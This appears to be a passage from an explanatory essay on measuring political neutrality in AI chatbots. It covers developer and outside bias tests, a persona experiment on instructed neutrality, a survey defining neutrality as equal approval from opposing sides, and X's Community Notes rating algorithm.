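OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed signs of political bias. But most people ask about recipes, code and homework, so that figure depends heavily on how rarely politics comes up. If one reply in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

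Anthropic also tested its competitors' models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic probably didn't rig the test, since it reported two rivals ahead of its own models, although it did choose what to measure. A pair of prompts might consist of a request for an essay in favour of rent control and a request for one against it. A model that writes both equally well passes, even if it calls rent control a mistake whenever someone asks without taking a side. The test therefore measures whether a model treats partisans equally, but it reveals little about the default answers everyone else gets. OpenAI's set also includes neutrally worded questions, so it can detect a slant in those answers.

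Each company used its own model as the grader. Anthropic checked the grades against other models and found that GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of samples, while human graders agreed with one another on 85%. The models' agreement is useful, but it may partly reflect the kind of shared assumption Harding warned about, since developers train them on much the same text.

### Tests by outsiders

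In June 2026 the Washington Post ran a simpler test, reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The Post gave six models more than two dozen political questions from an earlier survey in which Americans had judged models' answers, and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter read the answers and marked whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check for consistency, the Post asked every question five times and had a small AI model sort the replies. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

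A developer's stated intentions appear to be a poor guide to its model's answers. Arya, which the right-wing network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college and raising taxes on the wealthy. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Gemini presented both sides in 93% of cases. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them.

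DeepSeek's model, from China, came close to OpenAI's. It argued against the death penalty, which China uses extensively. Official values may determine what a Chinese chatbot says about the Communist Party, but its answers to questions that the authorities don't police probably come from its training text.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the results. Anthropic said the test did not reflect how people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room for context. Both complaints have some merit, because a 30-word limit is very short and the Post reached the models through the API with its own instructions. But Gemini usually fit both sides into the same 30 words, so the limit cannot explain the whole difference.

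Presenting both sides is not always a virtue. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, Gemini presented both sides, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. By the Post's measure, this was Gemini's most distinctive success, but someone who thinks the question is settled would call it false balance.

Another outside test ranked the chatbots differently. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right.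 Whether Grok leans left or right, and whether Gemini is balanced or slanted, therefore depends on the questions and on what the graders count as bias.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with quizzes that place people on a political scale. It found that, despite the political pressure, only Grok had by then moved significantly with the politics of Washington.

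### When a model is told to have no preference

All these written defaults rely on a model behaving neutrally when a developer tells it to. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested a version of this assumption outside politics. Researchers often have models play survey respondents or customers. Ren and colleagues told models to play a person who either likes or dislikes risk, then asked whether that person would use a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one. If the person has no colour preference, their attitude to risk shouldn't affect the choice.

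The measure is how far the choice moves when only the attitude to risk changes. With two options, it works out as

shift = | P(tangerine, if the person likes risk) − P(tangerine, if the person avoids risk) |

A model that picks tangerine 70% of the time for the risk-lover and 45% for the cautious person has a shift of 0.25. Ren and colleagues counted anything above 0.15 as a failure. The model can favour one colour, even choosing pewter every time, as long as it does the same for both people.

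Ren and colleagues ran 477 simulated situations on each of five open models. When told in their instructions that a person had a definite preference, such as a strong liking for muted colours, the models failed in at most 3.6% of situations. When told that the person had no consistent leaning, they failed in 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model. The researchers call this difference the neutrality gap. The models could correctly report that the person had no colour preference, but their choices shifted anyway. In simulated investment decisions, adding irrelevant colours to the funds' brochures changed the measured effect of a person's attitude to risk by 25.5 percentage points.

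Part of the cause is how the models read the instructions. When a model compares the two phone cases, it looks back at the description of the person, including the part about risk. Blocking that step removed 72–88% of the unwanted shift, but it also weakened the effect of risk on decisions where risk should matter. A stated colour preference works differently. It replaces the value the model gives each option, which a statement of no preference can't do because it supplies no new value.

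The experiment used fairly small models playing invented people, and phone cases are a very different subject from abortion. Still, the result suggests that an instruction to take no side may be harder to follow than an instruction to take a particular side. A chatbot with memory may have stored that a user hunts, goes to church or lives in a big city. If it behaves like the models in this experiment, those details could tilt its answer about taxes even though it has been instructed to have no view and says it has none. A developer should therefore ask the same political question with different user profiles attached and compare the answers, because asking the model whether it is neutral would miss the fault.

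### Arguing with a published default

No official or company has produced a definition that every side would call neutral, but published definitions are still useful because people can object to their wording or check an AI's answers against them. Critics of the executive order can point to "such as DEI" and propose deleting it. The Post could compare OpenAI's promise of objectivity with 30-word answers about the electoral college, and OpenAI had to respond. Nobody could do either with Tay, because Microsoft had not written down what the bot was supposed to say after learning from the public.

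A written default also gives a developer something fixed to compare its model with after each round of training on users' chats. Writing a default doesn't ensure that the model follows it, as OpenAI found when it had a rule against flattery but no test for it. So each default on a contested subject needs a test. The developer should publish the questions, the grading instructions and the grader's identity, and preferably use some graders from outside the company. It should also say which defaults users and business customers can change, and record every revision with its reason. A tenants' union that thinks the model is unfair about rent control could then quote the rule, run the test itself and dispute the result.

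## A survey that defines neutrality as equal approval from opposing sides

When a government or company writes a definition of neutrality, its own staff usually decide whether an answer meets it. Another method is to ask people on opposing sides of an issue and call an answer neutral if both sides approve of it about equally. Researchers tested this method on American political questions in 2026. The social network X uses a related rule to decide which corrections appear under users' posts.

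### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible. They say there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political too, and that the idea of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. The technical obstacles include slants in a model's training and randomness in its choice of words. Because of that randomness, a model could be balanced on average and still give some people slanted answers.

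Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept a value such as tolerance as a starting point. They treat neutrality as a matter of degree, so they also propose eight techniques, at three levels, for getting closer to it.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining the question | Withholds useful information |
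| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering | Frustrates users, and the facts can hint at a view |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting every reasonable view | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and answers get long |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | The slant can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Answering everyone in the same way | Rules out personal advice |
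| One system | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own leanings | Reinforces what people already believe |
| One system | System transparency | Publishing the system's leanings | The leanings remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different slants | Users have to know the slants and compare them |

Some of these techniques are incompatible, since a chatbot can't give everyone the same answer and also mirror each user. A technique that suits one question can also be wrong for another. Fisher and colleagues wanted chatbots to present several views on questions of political opinion but to answer questions about universal human rights directly. In their tests of older models, GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to the political questions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did so for 68.8% of the human rights questions.

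The list also gives a developer no way to choose between two answers that both present several views, even if one of them argues well for rent control and badly against it.

### Maximum equal approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw on research into mediation to argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people on both sides. They therefore measure whether people on each side approve of an answer. This is a form of neutrality of effect, but it covers only the effect on approval, so an answer that both sides like equally could still change how people vote.

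Their definition has two parts. The first is the Pareto frontier, a term from economics. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The second part picks the answer on the frontier that the two sides approve of most equally. If s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' average approval of an answer y, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

maximum equal approval = the answer y on the frontier with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

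Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should cap rents, and supporters and opponents of rent control score four possible answers. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for a cap | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Argues against a cap | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Gives both cases | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Declines to answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | No |

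The refusal has the smallest gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both groups prefer the answer that gives both cases. That answer has the smallest gap of the remaining three, so it counts as the neutral one. Without the first part of the definition, a developer could achieve perfect neutrality with answers that both groups dislike equally.

There are other ways to measure balance besides the gap. Suppose one answer scores 0.60 with supporters and 0.62 with opponents, while another scores 0.75 and 0.61. The first has the smaller gap, but a rule that maximises the approval of the less satisfied side would choose the second. That seems better, since supporters approve of it much more and opponents' approval falls by only 0.01. In theory the two rules agree if developers can adjust answers finely enough to find one on the frontier that both sides like equally. Stray and colleagues tried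 three such rules on their data and found that the choice made little difference.

### What 7,434 Americans approved of

The survey covered 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, deportation and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue, Stray and colleagues took ten questions from Reddit posts and lightly edited them. Some were neutral ("What are your opinions on gun control?") and others were loaded ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?").

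Each of the 200 questions received eight answers of about 150 words. Five were default answers, one each from Llama Maverick, Grok 4.1, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced these, so the default results describe an earlier generation. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced one, which gave each side a paragraph of equal length and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. The order of the two sides varied.

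The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four of the issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "This AI response is fair", which produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counts as 0, a neutral rating as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1.

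| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it was most equally approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
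| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

People who disagreed about a policy could still approve of the same answer. Both sides rated the balanced answers almost equally, and these were the most equally approved answers on 12 of the 20 issues. Grok's default answers were just as even on average, but both sides liked them less, so they were on the frontier for only one issue. They were also even partly because they leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation.

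On average, people's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side. When they rated fairness instead, the drop was at most 2%. Approval fell much more on a few issues. It dropped by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funds to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote that there were not two sides to the question of school vouchers.

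These scores are moderate. An average of 0.68 falls between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree", and is closer to "agree". Participants were also rating answers to questions they hadn't written. Even so, their approval fell when the question was charged, and someone who has asked a loaded question may be less patient with a balanced reply. Models also cover fewer perspectives once a user reveals a belief, according to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026).

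Stray and colleagues tested only eight answers to each question, so the real frontier may be higher than the one they measured. A balanced answer written differently could get more approval from both sides.

### Community Notes

Since 2021, X has run a system that uses a similar idea to learn from its users. It started as a pilot called Birdwatch and is now called Community Notes. Users write notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. X displays a note under the post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

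An early version of Birdwatch recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were helpful, which left it vulnerable to organised groups. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that Twitter's staff developed instead. The software tries to predict every rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, measures the note's helpfulness after allowing for generosity and viewpoint. The software calculates the positions from the ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, by placing people who rate notes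 similarly close together.

A note appears only if i_n is at least 0.40. To see why this requires support from both sides, suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and they stand at either +1 or −1 on the scale. The first note gets 90 helpful ratings from one side and 10 unhelpful ratings from the other. It passes the old 84% rule. But the software can explain those ratings by placing the note at 0.5 on the scale, with i_n at 0.3:

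- For raters on the note's side, 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.
- For raters on the other side, 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.

The first note therefore stays hidden. A second note fails the old rule because 75% of raters on each side find it helpful. Since approval is the same on both sides, the note's position is 0 and i_n is 0.55, so the note appears. The real software also penalises large values, especially of i_n, so it attributes ratings to a note's general helpfulness only when viewpoint cannot account for them.

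In survey experiments by Wojcik and colleagues, notes chosen in this way made people less likely to agree with misleading claims. On Twitter, people who saw the notes were less likely to share the annotated posts. So notes with broad approval can also be accurate, at least when they are short corrections that contributors have already checked and debated.

The system's main weakness is that it leaves most notes unpublished. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes and found that X had published 10.85% of the notes. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams, but only 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Some of the unpublished notes were surely bad. But readers may take a missing note as a sign that the post is accurate, and notes are least likely to be published on the subjects where people disagree most.

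A single left-right scale also misses some disagreements. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second scale, largely independent of the first, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, compared with 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second scale to the software would not get the divisive notes published under the present rule, because their i_n would still be low. It would let X see that a different dispute was keeping them unpublished and decide whether notes must also win approval from both sides of that dispute.

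X also has to decide how much to trust each rater. A small minority casts most of the ratings. The standard formula gives equal weight to raters who consider a note's quality and those who only support their own side, a problem that *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tries to correct. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), people who call a note helpful may get negative feedback if the system later classifies it as unhelpful. This discourages careless rating, but gives honest raters with minority views a reason to guess how everyone else will rate.

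Community Notes can show nothing when no note wins support from both sides. A chatbot has to reply somehow, and people notice a refusal.

### Two sides or six

Equal approval depends on who defines the sides. Stray and colleagues chose the issues by hand and divided people by one question on each. For guns, they asked whether the government should "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights" (the constitutional right to bear arms).

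Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked the same question and found six viewpoints. They had 1,208 Americans write down their own opinions on some of 60 subjects and vote on one another's statements, and then grouped people who voted alike. Participants also rated how well answers from eight models represented their views, on a scale from 1 to 5. A viewpoint counts as covered if the people who hold it give the answer an average of at least 4:

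coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found

The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider reasonable in public debate. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) had proposed that a model could answer with every view in that range. Suppose an answer about guns covers only two of six viewpoints: the demand for stricter laws, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed position, which about 5% held. Its coverage is two out of six, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of supporters raises the score to about 0.66.

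The models' average coverage was between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the score only to 0.69. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with an earlier study in which people judged the models' political slant. On the 15 questions the two studies shared, models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. With only seven models, this could be chance. But the pattern is plausible, because a bland, centrist answer could seem neutral while leaving many people out.

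Stray and colleagues object that adding perspectives always improves coverage, even when it makes an answer too long or puts off people who hold other views. In practice, long answers might lose some coverage, because people whose view gets one sentence out of six may not feel well represented. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that anyone measuring coverage should also check what share of the views in an answer are held by real people, since a model could otherwise pad its answers with positions nobody takes.

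Measuring coverage can detect when an answer about guns ignores people who want both some regulation and broad gun rights. It can miss when an answer mentions everyone but treats one side's case with contempt, a fault that measuring equal approval can detect.

Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides with a method that groups people by their opinions. If a developer wants k sides from a population of n people, the method guarantees fair representation to any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views. In a town of 1,000, allowing two sides protects groups of at least 500, and allowing five protects groups of at least 200. A group of 150 has no guarantee in either case. The developer doesn't have to judge which ideas deserve to be represented, but somebody still has to choose k.

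### Small groups and people outside the survey

A more basic objection is that treating two sides equally can preserve an injustice when one side has much more power. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities are often the less powerful side, and that equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one. They add that openly favouring the weaker side could drive the other side away from the shared source of information, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be better.

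The first reply works only when the minority forms a side of its own. One of the survey's issues was whether transgender athletes should have to compete on teams that match their sex at birth. Transgender people are a small part of the population, so their ratings hardly affect their side's average. Both sides could approve of an answer equally even if most transgender people found it insulting. A developer can check for this by reporting approval among the people a policy most affects, even if it doesn't count them as a separate side.

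Unlike thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a survey can include people who never use chatbots. This survey recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Its sample therefore excluded people without internet access and probably included few of the immigrants whom mass deportation would affect.

The definition doesn't depend on American politics, since it needs only the opposing sides of a particular issue. Even within the United States, positions on labour unions and the death penalty did not fit neatly on the liberal-conservative scale, and most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. But the answer about abortion that opposing sides would approve of equally would probably be different in Ireland or Nigeria. A developer could give each country its own answer and abandon uniform neutrality, or use one answer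 everywhere and decide whose sides count.

Some places may also have too few raters, or raters who cannot speak freely. X published 7.76% of the notes written in Greek, below the overall rate, mainly because few people rated them. After adjusting for this, Andreou and Sirivianos put the Greek rate at 11.68%. When Meta planned to expand its version of community notes outside the United States, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, listed safeguards in repressive countries among the factors to consider. If people are afraid to defend one side, equal approval among those who respond is weak evidence of neutrality.

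### Whether a false answer can win

Opposing sides can approve equally of a false answer if they share the mistake or if both dislike the truth. Suppose a study finds that a city's rent cap helped existing tenants much less than supporters claim, but also reduced construction much less than opponents claim. Both sides may prefer an answer that leaves out the study.

Stray and colleagues limit their definition to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and exclude questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing, though they say the two are hard to separate because people also disagree about which sources to trust. They expect that seeking approval from both sides will push models towards accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, but they say this still needs testing.

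Their expectation is plausible for falsehoods that help one side. If an answer about rent control invents a statistic that favours landlords, tenants have a reason to object. But neither side has much reason to object to an omission that flatters both, and nobody can object to an error they don't recognise. The Birdwatch experiments are encouraging but inconclusive, because Birdwatch contributors were looking for errors, whereas survey participants only said whether they approved.

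So a developer should check the facts first and use approval to choose among accurate answers. This also guards against false balance, which participants complained about in roughly one in ten of the few balanced answers that they strongly disliked.

### Recording which side a rating comes from

Training on feedback ordinarily combines everyone's ratings, so the result depends on who uses the product. In the survey, GPT's default answers averaged 0.60 from conservatives and 0.72 from liberals, while the balanced answers averaged 0.68 and 0.69. If half the raters are liberal, the balanced answers have the higher overall average, 0.685 to 0.66. If 80% are liberal, the default answers score higher, 0.696 to 0.688. The two are tied when about 73% of raters are liberal. A chatbot whose users lean heavily one way could therefore learn to keep a slanted default, even though every rating counts equally.

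A developer can detect this only if it knows which side each rating comes from. It can ask people for their positions on the issue, as the survey did. A general political label is less useful, because many people's opinions don't follow it. Some people also don't give one. In the data that Zhang and colleagues published, 12.1% of the Brazilian sample preferred not to state their political orientation, and another 15.6% said they did not think of themselves in those terms. Grouping such people by how they rate answers, as Community Notes does, would avoid having to ask but would create a political profile they never agreed to. It would be safer to ask volunteers, keep their positions separate from their accounts and chats, and use their ratings only for training and testing on contested subjects.

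Recording which side raters are on also gives them a reason to understate their approval. In the rent example, suppose opponents of a cap pretend to dislike the balanced answer and lower its score from 0.66 to 0.46, while supporters still give it 0.68. The answer in favour of a cap now does at least as well with both sides, so the balanced answer is no longer on the frontier. Of the two one-sided answers that remain, the one against a cap has the smaller gap, so the opponents get the answer they wanted. Raters recruited at random would find this harder to organise than users who choose when to click. The developer can also publish each side's scores over time, so that outsiders can see a sudden drop and ask whether the answer changed or the raters did.
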